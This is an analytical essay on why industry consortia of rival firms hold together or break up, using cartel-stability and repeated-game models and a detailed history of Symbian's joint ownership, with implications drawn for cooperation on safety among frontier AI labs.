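# Industry consortia that pooled risk among rivals, why some held and others broke up, and what this means for frontier AI labs

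## What did rival firms pool, and what counts as defection?

An industry consortium is a lasting arrangement in which competing firms share money, staff, information or rules for a stated purpose. It is much looser than a merger because the members remain rivals and keep their own owners, customers, products and, usually, laboratories. Examples include chip makers that joined together against Japanese entrants, the aircraft maker Airbus, the big airline alliances and the companies behind Wi-Fi (Cozzolino and Rothaermel, 2018). Some consortia have lasted for decades, while others broke up when members left or built competing versions of what they had agreed to share.

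A firm can also share technology without joining a consortium, by doing the research alone and then selling the results. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, class this as cooperation after the fact. By then everyone knows the research worked. Members of a consortium commit money, or give up some freedom of action, before they know whether the research will work, so they pool risk as well as cost. Which risk they pool depends a good deal on the kind of consortium.

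### Four forms of consortium

The tightest form of pooling is a jointly owned company, which several parent firms create and fund to do work for all of them. According to WIPO (2011), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a joint company takes more coordination than a research partnership for a single project and makes it far harder to change partners, but it gives the parents more room to redefine its goals as they go. Firms mostly choose this form when a product costs more to develop than any of them wants to spend alone. They may also fear a dominant supplier. If every firm in an industry needs the same component and only one outsider sells it, that outsider can raise the price or favour whichever customer it likes. A jointly owned source helps protect them against that. Symbian, which the British firm Psion and several phone makers set up in 1998, let its owners split the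 cost of a mobile phone operating system and avoid depending on a single outside software company for one.

Pre-competitive research is research whose results rivals agree to share because they will compete later, on the products made from it. A pool for such research needs a budget and a programme, and often a laboratory, but no common product. The members share the cost of the work and the chance that it leads nowhere. The blog Nintil, drawing on a 1994 study by Gibson and Rogers, adds some less obvious motives, such as access to scarce talent and research facilities. SEMATECH, the American chip makers' joint programme on manufacturing methods, is the usual example. The sharing does stop before products are sold. Adams and Link (2017) found, in a sample of joint research ventures supported by a US government programme, that partners who brought anything to market did so separately, so as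 not to split the revenue.

In a standards body, firms agree on technical rules that let their products work together. Each member still pays for its own product development, but the members pool the risk that nobody adopts the technology. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) explains that without a clear standard, buyers put off a purchase because they fear being stuck with the wrong design, and the firms that would make complementary products wait too. This happened with quadraphonic sound, a four-channel successor to stereo. CBS, JVC and RCA each sponsored a different system, there was little recorded music for any of them, and listeners were slow to buy.

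Firms can reach compatibility without a standards body. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) describes three alternatives to committee negotiation: leaving adoption to the market, following a leading firm, and using converters between systems. Wi-Fi was standardized by a committee of the engineers' association IEEE. Simcoe and Watson recount that competing chip makers still shipped products before the standard was final, while pushing the committee towards the technology they were already selling.

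A safety body deals with harm that spreads from one firm to the rest. After a serious accident, the public and the government may turn against the whole industry, including careful firms, so each firm has a stake in how carefully its competitors work. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, for roughly that reason. An industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members is a self-regulatory organisation, and some work under a government agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring such an organisation in September 2026, modelled on the US regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

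Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this kind of shared harm with two firms developing a risky technology such as AI. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster is zero as long as neither firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Once the leading firm's capabilities do, the risk becomes positive and can grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead. A cautious firm therefore cannot protect itself through caution alone. This is the main difference from a research pool, where a firm that distrusts its partners can leave and do the work itself.

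Real consortia often mix these forms, and scholars also classify them in other ways. Gerges-Yammine and Ter Wal (2023), in *Firm exit from open multiparty alliances*, group research consortia with standards bodies because both have open membership, unlike the closed alliances that researchers study more often. Openness brings in more contributors, but it also means that members may know little about one another and have trouble judging whom to trust.

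### Five kinds of defection

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) describes a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. In a consortium, a firm defects when it takes a private gain at the expense of a pool it belongs to or was expected by the others to join. Calling an act defection does not imply that it is wrong. A firm may be right to leave a badly run research pool, for example. The paper also points out that a price war is a collective action problem, since the sellers would all earn more if they kept prices up, but each undercuts the rest and customers benefit. Antitrust law exists to protect that sort of competition.

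**Exit** is defection by leaving openly. The other members see it at once, which can lead them to leave too. ESCP Business School's *Should I stay or should I go?*, a digest of the study by Gerges-Yammine and Ter Wal, covers the nine most influential open alliances in the mobile phone sector between 2000 and 2012. Firms tended to copy peers that left. They had trouble judging a new technology's prospects, so they treated a competitor's departure as information, and following a rival out also preserved the balance between the two. Firms at the centre of the industry's network of partnerships copied less because they had better information and more resources. If enough members leave, the rest may abandon a sound technology.

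**Free riding** means taking the benefits of a pool while contributing less than one's share. The other members know whether a firm has paid its fee, but they can't so easily tell whether it sent its best engineers or held back its most useful results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free riding among the things that undermine collective investment in AI safety. Companies are tempted to free ride because they can read what their rivals publish about a safety problem without spending anything on it themselves.

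**Building a rival version** of the shared technology produces a fork, which may be incompatible with the original. Microsoft tried to fork the programming language Java in the 1990s. The other members see a fork when it ships, though often not while it is in development, and they can't always tell whether the split was deliberate. A simple game in Simcoe and Watson is useful here. Two firms choose between two technologies. Each gets a private benefit *b* from using the one it prefers, perhaps because it holds the patents, and a further benefit *c* if both firms make the same choice.

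Forking arises when *c* is positive for one firm and negative for the other, because compatibility would expose that other firm to more competition. If *b* is larger than the magnitude of *c* for both firms, each goes its own way and the fork is stable. This can be efficient when variety is worth more than compatibility. If *c* matters more, one firm keeps trying to restore compatibility and the other keeps moving away. This continues until the market makes the dispute irrelevant or the payoffs change, for example because a court or a major customer enforces compatibility. Such a party is an outside backstop, meaning a government, insurer or customer outside the pool that can penalize firms for leaving or cheating.

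Two firms can also end up with incompatible products even when neither wants that. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 2 for both firms, so each would rather adopt its rival's technology than stand alone with its own. In one equilibrium, each firm chooses at random and backs its own technology three times in four. Their choices then fail to match five times in eight. Each firm's expected payoff is 1.5, though it could have had 2 by joining the other. Simcoe and Watson call this outcome fragmentation and treat it as a failure to coordinate. Treating it as defection would be a mistake. The remedy is also different, since both firms gain from a negotiated settlement, though one may be hard to reach if they have already sunk a lot of money into their own designs.

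**Concealing information or breaking the rules while a member** is the hardest kind of defection to detect, because the firm still pays its fees and attends meetings while the others keep their side of the bargain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example involving states, which may sign a safety agreement and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies. Concealment also makes other defections more attractive. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys them. The longer that delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more attractive it becomes to break an understanding to go slowly.

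**Refusing to join** is as visible as exit, but the members have less hold over a firm that refuses, because it has signed nothing and may owe them nothing. A holdout is a firm that refuses to join and matters to the pool's aim, and which firms matter depends on that aim. A research pool can usually do without one more laboratory. A standards body may be in trouble if the owner of an essential patent stays out, and a safety body may be in worse trouble if the most reckless firm in the industry does. Some reasons for refusing are respectable. For instance, a company that earns its money from licence fees has little reason to join a standards body that demands free use of its members' patents.

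### Lasting and succeeding

Whether a consortium lasted and whether it succeeded need separate tests, though people tend to treat survival as success. A consortium lasted if it kept operating with the members its purpose required. Some turnover is normal, so a changed list of names isn't a failure in itself. A consortium succeeded if it achieved what its founders set out to get, such as a working product, a widely used standard or fewer accidents. It can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a consortium that finishes its work and closes has succeeded without lasting.

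There is some evidence on why a consortium's survival doesn't always match its results. Olk and Young (1997), in *Why members stay in or leave an R&D consortium*, analysed questionnaires from 184 member organisations of US research consortia. The decision to stay or leave was related to performance, but also to the conditions of membership: how far the consortium's work involved the firm's own knowledge, the firm's ties to other members, what it was learning, and what alternatives it had. The pattern was different in consortia that performed poorly. The survey can't show that any one of these conditions caused a firm to stay. Still, if alternatives and ties matter as well as results, a consortium's long life is only weak evidence of good results.

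Whether a venture succeeded depends on its aim. The ventures that Adams and Link sampled did badly by a commercial test, bringing in far less revenue than they cost. The partners met delays in getting to market, lost intellectual property, and often ran into problems because they were potential competitors. But the government had supported these ventures, and a government may care about spillover, the part of one firm's research benefit that reaches other firms without payment. A comparison of the partners' revenues and costs leaves out that benefit.

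Safety bodies are even harder to judge. Where serious accidents are rare, ten years without one may be due to good inspections or to luck, and you can't tell which by counting accidents.

### The frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the most capable level, which keeps moving. *Our mission*, from the labs' safety consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a model can trail the newest release and still qualify. The companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, which some 2026 sources call SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists all five, along with the chip maker Nvidia, as signatories of an AI safety accord that the White House published on 29 September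 2026. The pledges are voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed both as members in mid-2025. The case for pooling safety work starts from the competitive pressure among these companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fierce competition may distort how a lab weighs the costs and benefits of responsible development, and proposes joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues add that such a race can leave safety below the level that the companies would prefer. Like the nuclear operators, the labs also have reason to fear one another's accidents.

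## When does it pay a member to leave?

Members can usually leave a consortium, so it lasts only while each does better inside than outside. Economists first worked out this comparison for cartels, which are groups of firms that restrict output to keep prices up. Research pools differ from cartels, but in both, members bear a cost that outsiders avoid.

### When one firm leaves

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and cut output. The rest sell as much as they like at the higher price. Outsiders always earn more than members, but a member that leaves will sell more, and the price will fall. Leaving therefore pays only if an outsider would earn more with *k* − 1 members remaining than the firm earns now as one of *k* members.

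A cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). With a finite number of firms there is always a stable cartel, though it may be small. In one example, with straight-line demand and costs that rise with the square of output, three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms. With exactly four firms, each earns 0.125 under ordinary competition. If three of them form a cartel, each member earns about 0.145 and the outsider about 0.169, so all four gain and the outsider gains most. A member that left would earn only 0.142, and the outsider would earn 0.167 by joining, so neither would gain by switching.

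A research or safety pool can fail where this cartel holds. Suppose each member pays 4 and receives 1.5 for every member in the pool. With five members, each receives 7.5, or 3.5 after the fee. If outsiders receive the benefit too, perhaps because the pool publishes everything, a firm that leaves saves 4 and loses only the 1.5 that its own membership produced. It gains 2.5 by leaving a pool of any size, so no pool is internally stable, even though the five firms would get nothing without one. Such a pool would hold only if a member's own contribution were worth more to it than the fee, or if an outside backstop made leaving costly.

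Now suppose that only members benefit, and that a firm's best alternative, such as doing the research alone, is worth 3. Five members earn 3.5 each and stay. If one leaves, the other four would earn only 2 each by staying, so they leave too. The first firm may leave for a reason that has little to do with how well the pool works, such as an outside offer worth 4. It gains 0.5 by accepting, and the other four lose 0.5 each as they fall back on their alternatives.

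A sixth member would have prevented this, because six members earn 5 each, and if one left, the other five would still earn 3.5 each. Quickly replacing the member who left would also have worked, because an outsider whose alternative is worth 3 would earn 3.5 by joining the remaining four. Once everyone has left, no firm will restart the pool alone, because a single member would lose 2.5. The five-member pool therefore passes the test for internal stability but can still collapse if one member leaves. The test covers firms that move one at a time, and d'Aspremont and colleagues note that firms leaving in groups would need a different analysis.

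### Cooperation over many rounds

Rivals in a consortium deal with one another repeatedly, so each can make its future conduct depend on what the others do now. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every period whether to cooperate or defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, define its four payoffs:

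- *T*, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects.

They rank in that order, with *T* the highest. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of one unit of profit earned next period. It is about 0.91 if the interest rate is 10% per period, and lower if the relationship might end before that profit arrives.

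Suppose each firm cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A firm that cooperates earns *R* in every period. A firm that defects earns *T* once and *P* from then on. Cooperation pays if *R*/(1 − δ) is at least *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so firms can cooperate even if they value next period's profit only half as much as today's. If *T* rises to 20, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89. The highest interest rate at which cooperation survives drops from 100% per period to about 12%. A large prize for winning weakens cooperation even when the rewards of cooperating haven't changed.

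The larger prize would also give two firms reason to negotiate a way of sharing it, if they could trust each other to hand it over. With *T* at 20 and *S* at 0, firms that took turns defecting would average 10 each per period, far more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

The chance of a breakthrough also raises the threshold. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, models two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Without innovation, the threshold is 0.5. If there is a 20% chance in each period that one firm's innovation drives the other out of the market, the threshold rises to 0.625, because neither firm can count on the cooperation lasting. More members make cooperation harder too. Without innovation, the threshold is 0.67 for three firms and 0.8 for five.

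A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible, and in laboratory games it makes cooperation much more common, but many players still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers on these games. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, when people had some experience, about 14% cooperated where the discount factor was too low, compared with 49% where it was high enough.

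One reason is the sucker's payoff, which the formula leaves out. A firm that sends its best engineers to a joint laboratory risks being the only one that does. Suppose it thinks its partner is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to defect every time. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if δ is at least (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*). With *S* = 0, this raises the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. In the pooled experiments, 56% cooperated where the discount factor met this stricter condition and 16% where it didn't. These were individuals playing for money, and a company's board may reason differently.

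Doubts about others can also spread through a larger group. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) models a large population in which some players copy their partner's last move and others always defect. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators starts above a tipping point; otherwise, defection takes over. Harsher punishment of defectors helps, but with sharply diminishing returns.

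### When the others find out late

The basic condition assumes that the other firm responds after one period. If a defection stays hidden for *m* periods, the defector collects *T* in each of them. δ to the power *m* must then reach the old threshold, so the new threshold for δ is the *m*-th root of the old one. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same for price agreements.

| Periods before the other firm responds | Threshold if *T* = 5 | Threshold if *T* = 20 |
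|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Research pools are particularly exposed to this problem because free riding on effort is hard to spot. *R&D cooperation and product market competition* (Cabral, 2000) models partners who can see whether the research succeeded but not how hard the other firm tried. In one equilibrium, both firms make a full effort but abandon the project with some probability each time it fails. This threat deters slacking because a firm that slacks makes failure, and so abandonment, more likely. But since failure can also be bad luck, a pool will sometimes break up when nobody has cheated.

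Fear of a shared disaster can make it less important to detect a rival's progress quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, pacing means deliberately slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race, and quick detection doesn't help. If the risk is high enough, each firm can sustain pacing however long its rival's progress stays hidden. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can hold only if the delay before a rival sees new capabilities is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten this delay.

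Detection also has to leave time for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, one of which may secretly continue. The time available for detection is the time the cheating country needs to catch up with the leader, minus the time a response takes to go into effect. If catching up took twelve months and a response took nine, for example, the other country would have to discover the breach within three.

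### How spillovers change joint research

Pooling can also change how much research firms choose to do. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete by choosing how much to produce. Research that lowers a firm's unit cost by 1 also lowers its rival's by β, the rate of spillover, which lies between 0 and 1.

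A firm's research lowers its rival's costs but also makes the firm a tougher competitor. In this model the two effects cancel out when β is 0.5. Above 0.5, each firm's research helps its rival on balance. A firm working alone ignores this benefit, while firms that set their research jointly take it into account and do more. Below 0.5, each firm's research hurts its rival on balance, so firms that plan jointly do less.

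If the slope of demand multiplied by the research-cost parameter is 2, joint planning raises research by 78% when the spillover rate β is 0.8 and cuts it by 40% when β is 0.2. Production rises and falls with research, so customers also benefit from joint planning when spillovers are high.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the two firms are identical, demand is linear, and the cost of research rises with the square of the amount. The firms also know in advance what the research will achieve, and they still compete when they sell. The most important assumption for a consortium is probably that both firms carry out the research they agreed to, because the model then shows what they would gain from an agreement but leaves out the incentive to break it.

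Kesteloot and Veugelers (1995), in *Stable R&D Cooperation with Spillovers*, account for that temptation by modelling firms that deal with each other repeatedly. High spillovers raise the profits from cooperation, but they can also raise the gain from cheating, because a firm that cuts its own research still benefits from its partner's. If the firms sell competing products, cooperation may therefore be easier to sustain in applied research, where spillovers are lower, than in fundamental research. This is a problem for pre-competitive pools, because they do the kind of general research in which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, expect spillovers to be higher. Kesteloot and Veugelers also find that partners have less reason to cheat if they deliberately share technology as well as coordinating their spending.

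### Unequal firms, side payments and mistakes

Real firms differ in size, and they may care which rivals they share a pool with, as in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of alliances. A large firm can be harder to keep in an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms with different production capacities that agree to keep prices up. The larger one can sell more by cheating, and the smaller one can do less to punish it. Even if sales are divided in proportion to capacity, the threshold equals the larger firm's share of total capacity, so it is 0.5 for equal firms and 0.75 if one is three times the size of the other. Giving the larger firm a bigger share of sales wouldn't help, because the smaller one would then have more reason to cheat.

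Members can also pay a firm to stay. In the five-member pool, suppose one firm's alternative rises from 3 to 4, so it needs another 0.5 to stay. The other four would each lose 0.5 if the pool collapsed, so they could pay 0.125 each and still earn 3.375. If the firm's alternative were worth 6, they would have to pay it 2.5 in total, which is more than the 2 they would lose in a collapse, so they would let it go.

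The general condition in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) is that a member stays if the most it could get by deviating is no more than its current payoff plus the payments from other members that it would forfeit. The payments it has promised them don't affect its choice, because it owes that money either way. In practice, a firm that quits may stop paying unless a contract or an outside backstop holds it to the promise. Side payments also give every member a reason to exaggerate how good its alternative to staying is.

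A firm has to forecast what its alternative is worth, and it may get this wrong. If a member of the five-firm pool thinks its alternative is worth 4 when it is worth 2, it leaves and ends up 1.5 worse off, and it brings down the pool for everyone else. Firms can also misjudge their partners. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, work out when two players can cooperate fully if neither knows how patient the other is. Even a patient firm may have reason to defect first if it expects its partner to defect soon.

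Some evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the risks they face. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected more caution when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and this held across the statistical models. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the researchers included.

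## Why did Symbian's owners leave while Android's licensees stayed?

Symbian and Android were both platforms, shared technical bases on which other firms build products, and rival phone makers used them in competing handsets. They differed in who owned them. Several phone makers owned Symbian jointly, and by the end of 2008 all of them except Nokia had sold their shares. Google alone owned Android, and most of its licensees stayed even though they had no shares and no vote.

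### From the founding to the last departures

In June 1998 Psion, a British maker of handheld computers, moved its software division into a new company with the phone makers Nokia and Ericsson. The division's main asset was EPOC, an operating system for small battery-powered devices, which later became Symbian OS. Thal Larsen (1998) reported in *Psion makes mobile phone pact* that Nokia and Ericsson would put £40 million into the venture and pay Psion another £20.5 million. Psion needed the help, since its handhelds were struggling against cheaper ones that ran Microsoft's Windows CE, and observers doubted that it could afford to adapt EPOC to other devices by itself.

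The phone makers feared that Microsoft would dominate smartphone software. Sloley reported a week after the launch that Symbian's head of marketing, Juha Christensen, denied the venture was about beating Microsoft and described the company as a partner. Microsoft apparently saw a threat anyway. Motorola had announced in June that it would join but took four months to sign, and industry sources told The Independent that Microsoft had pressed it hard to stay out.

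Symbian charged $5 for each smartphone and $10 for each larger device. According to Sloley, estimates for a Windows CE licence were in the high twenties. Symbian gave every licensee the same terms, whether or not it owned shares. Christensen didn't want people from two phone makers to sit next to each other on a plane and find out that one company had the better deal.

Panasonic's phone business bought 9% of Symbian in May 1999 (Symbian, 1999), and Siemens, Samsung and Sony Ericsson later became shareholders too. The shareholders planned to float the company on the stock market once it had products that sold in volume, if market conditions allowed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Psion plans to float Symbian*. They never did, and Symbian took four years to get into a mass-market phone, the Nokia 7650 of 2002.

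Motorola was the first founder to leave. The owners had agreed not to sell shares for five years, and The Independent's *Motorola dumps Symbian stake* reports that Motorola sold its 19% as soon as that period ended, in August 2003. Nokia and Psion paid £57 million for it. Symbian was growing quickly at the time. Licensees had shipped 2.68 million Symbian phones in the first half of 2003, up from 0.23 million a year earlier, according to The Register's *Motorola* (2003). But Motorola now preferred Java as its base for applications and was also developing phones that ran Linux and Microsoft's software. Sources told The Independent that these plans had caused friction with Nokia. Motorola kept its Symbian licence, so it could still make Symbian phones after it gave up its part in running the pool.

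Psion was the next owner to leave. It had put £29 million in cash into Symbian and expected about £135 million from selling its stake, its chairman said in a statement reproduced by Spence (2004) in *Psion Shareholder Approve Disposal of Symbian Stake*. Nokia was to buy the stake and would have ended up with 63.3% of Symbian. Ericsson's chief executive urged the other owners to use their right to buy some of the shares themselves, The Register (2004) reported. Sony Ericsson, Panasonic and Siemens did so, spending about £94 million including new capital, and Nokia finished with 47.9%. Panasonic's president said in Symbian's announcement (2004) that the system needed a broad and balanced set of owners if many manufacturers were to keep supporting it.

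That arrangement lasted four years. In June 2008 Nokia offered about €264 million for the 52% it didn't own, according to *Nokia to acquire Symbian make it open source* (Windows Blog, 2008). Ericsson had already promised to sell, as had Sony Ericsson, Panasonic and Siemens, which had paid to keep Nokia's stake below half. Ericsson (2008) gave the simplest reason of any owner, that it no longer made mobile phones.

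| Owner | Mid-1998 | Planned, with Motorola | Before Motorola's sale, 2003 | After it, October 2003 | July 2004 | End of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psion | 40% | 31% | 25.3% | 31.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Nokia | 30% | 23% | 19.0% | 32.2% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Ericsson | 30% | 23% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Motorola | 0 | 23% | 19.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panasonic | 0 | 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 0 |
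| Samsung | 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Siemens | 0 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Sony Ericsson | 0 | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 13.1% | 0 |

Nokia planned to give Symbian's code to a non-profit Symbian Foundation, which would license it free of charge. NTT DOCOMO's *Mobile leaders to unify the Symbian software platform* (2008) lists Sony Ericsson, Motorola, Samsung and LG among the founding members, along with chip makers and network operators. In the autumn of 2010 Samsung and Sony Ericsson announced that they had no further plans to use Symbian. That left the Japanese operator DOCOMO as the only other major user, and Nokia took the work back in-house. In February 2011 Nokia chose Windows Phone for its future smartphones, adopting software from Microsoft, the company Symbian's founders had feared.

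### Owners who were also customers

Symbian's managers reported to a board of phone makers who were also their customers. Former executives told The Register's *Symbian's Secret History* (2010) that this caused trouble from the start, because the owners could settle a question among themselves and then impose the answer. They said Nokia vetoed a deal with Metrowerks, whose programming tools would have made developers' work easier. Motorola later bought Metrowerks. The former executives also said Nokia blocked every attempt at a flotation, which would have given Symbian real independence.

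The hardest fight was over the user interface, the screens and menus through which people operate a phone. Christensen believed that whoever owned it would also win the developers, and much of the value would follow. Nokia saw this too. While Symbian's designers worked on an interface called Pearl, Nokia secretly built its own, Series 60, and showed it to Symbian only late in the process. One executive told The Register that a senior vice-president had been quite open that Nokia did this because it didn't want the competition. Symbian had always invited licensees to customise its system, so Nokia was within its rights to build an interface. But the secrecy made this look like defection, because Symbian kept spending on a design that its most important customer had already decided to replace.

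Another dispute put newcomers at a disadvantage. Engineers have to adapt an operating system to a phone's chips before it can run. Nokia and Ericsson told Symbian to leave this work to them, so Symbian's own version had gaps that firms joining later had to fill. Smaller licensees often lacked the engineers that Nokia had for this work. A former executive told The Register that leaving it to Nokia and Ericsson may have been the worst single decision about the system's design.

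Outside Japan, Nokia released dozens of Symbian phones, while Siemens released one and Samsung brought only a handful to Europe, according to The Register. Michael Mace, who had competed with Symbian while at the handheld maker Palm, argues in Mobile Opportunity's *Is Symbian dead?* (2010) that the other owners eventually tired of paying for a joint venture that mostly supplied Nokia. He thinks Nokia came to dominate largely because its rivals' Symbian phones sold poorly, so Nokia did not simply push out smaller firms.

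Symbian's owners were on an unequal footing even though they paid the same licence fees. After 2004, 47.9 cents of every dollar of Symbian's profit belonged in principle to Nokia and 4.5 cents to Samsung, so a $5 fee cost Samsung much more, net of its share of the profit. Nokia had also pressed for lower royalties several years earlier, when Symbian was late with its software. And Nokia licensed Series 60 to Panasonic, Samsung and Siemens, as it noted when it bought Motorola's shares (Nokia, 2003). A firm that had joined the venture to avoid depending on Microsoft could now end up depending on its largest competitor.

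Each exit from the five-member pool left less for the remaining members. At Symbian, Nokia bought much of what the departing owners sold, and the budget kept growing. But each sale made the company look more like a Nokia subsidiary, which gave the next rival a reason to leave.

### Three interfaces on one system

After Symbian gave up on a common interface, its platform split into three. Nokia and its licensees used Series 60, later renamed S60. Sony Ericsson and Motorola used UIQ, which had begun as a Symbian design for touchscreens. DoCoMo's suppliers in Japan used MOAP. All three ran on the same underlying system, but applications drew their menus and responded to buttons through the interface layer, so a developer who had written a program for S60 had to rework and retest it for UIQ.

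In the terms of Simcoe and Watson's game, this was a stable fork, because each phone maker valued its own interface more than compatibility with the others. Developers had to do much of the extra work. When Nokia executive Kai Öistämö presented the Foundation to journalists, he acknowledged that developers, chip makers and Nokia itself had all had to think about which interface to build for, according to Windows Blog's *Symbian Foundation answering the questions* (2008). The Foundation was supposed to merge the three interfaces.

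By then Symbian ran on enough phones, but it had too few applications. Licensees sold 6.67 million Symbian phones in 2003, and Öistämö claimed 200 million users in 2008. In 2010, by the figures Mace cites, Symbian had 390 million users and 7,000 applications, or about 0.02 for every thousand users. Apple's iPhone system had 60 million users and 225,000 applications, or 3.75 per thousand, and Android's ratio was close to that. These counts leave out Java programs, which also ran on Nokia's phones, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Some of it must be due to Apple's and Google's application stores, since Symbian had never been able to build its own.

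### Was it the governance or the technology?

Some people blame Symbian's failure on a committee of rivals being unable to run a software company, while others say Apple and Google made something better. Both explanations have support from well-placed people, including David Wood, an executive at Symbian from its first day. He studied the platform's rise and fall with the management scholar Joel West in 2013 and published his own history of it a year later.

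Mace blames Symbian's governance. He argues that the owners wanted to stop Microsoft from dominating phone software and to stop Symbian from dictating to them. Once Microsoft looked less dangerous, the second aim took priority, and the owners vetoed anything that might make customers loyal to the operating system rather than the handset. Judged by those aims, he points out, Symbian did what its founders wanted, but it was unfit to compete with Apple.

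The problem was recognized before the iPhone went on sale in 2007. INSEAD's case study *Symbian Ltd. and Nokia* (2005) describes how Nokia had diverged from its partners on key technical issues and become the leading force, which raised the question of whether the venture could continue. The dates of the exits also support Mace, since Motorola sold its stake in 2003 and Psion in 2004, before there were iPhones or Android phones to compete with.

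Mace's best-known example is weaker. He thinks that if Symbian's owners hadn't forced it to stop designing user interfaces, Quartz, the touchscreen design that became UIQ, would have given it a rival to the iPhone before the iPhone existed. But Sony Ericsson did sell two phones based on Quartz within a year, and the second, the P900, was popular with critics and buyers. Sony Ericsson then put its effort into simpler phones, which were selling very well. Perhaps an independent Symbian would have pushed the design harder, but a good touchscreen phone wasn't enough to create a mass market in 2003.

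Much of the early delay came from hardware and market problems and had little to do with politics. Some of the first chips had no memory management unit, a component that keeps programs from interfering with each other, and others were so faulty that engineers spent years writing code to work around the defects. Then the telecoms bubble burst, and phone makers cancelled risky projects. Later, the design itself was a problem. Tim Ocock, a former Symbian employee whom Mace quotes, thinks it suited phones with the functions of an electronic organiser and that nobody had designed it for web browsers or large numbers of applications. Arm's *Rest in peace Symbian* blames slow innovation, and notes that Nokia's first answer to the iPhone came 18 months later and needed a stylus.

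Wood's own 2012 list of mistakes contains some of each. It includes failing to see how much the mobile web browser would matter and not having a version for CDMA, a network technology common in the United States. It also includes tolerating fragmentation and failing to merge Symbian with S60. Nokia's size drove the other owners away, but its support also kept the company alive. Wood counts that long-term support among the successes, and the veterans whom The Register interviewed mostly agreed that Nokia had been Symbian's strongest backer and had not meant it to fail.

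Wood has considered what might have happened if Symbian had sold shares to companies such as IBM and Sun around 2000 and spent the money on its own interface. It would have depended less on phone makers and looked more like Android. *Blockbuster book lays out the first 20 years of the Smartphone Wars* (2014), The Register's review of his book, also recounts that Nokia wanted to take full control in 2004. Either change would have put one party in charge several years before the iPhone, and by 2008 it may have been too late for that to help.

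After 2008 Nokia owned all of Symbian and could overrule anyone, yet it still failed, which counts against a purely political explanation. Quarrels like those in the consortium arose inside Nokia itself. The Register's *Why Nokia failed* (2011) describes rival teams there that spent some 2,000 person-years on interfaces that didn't work, although about 80% of the underlying code needed no change.

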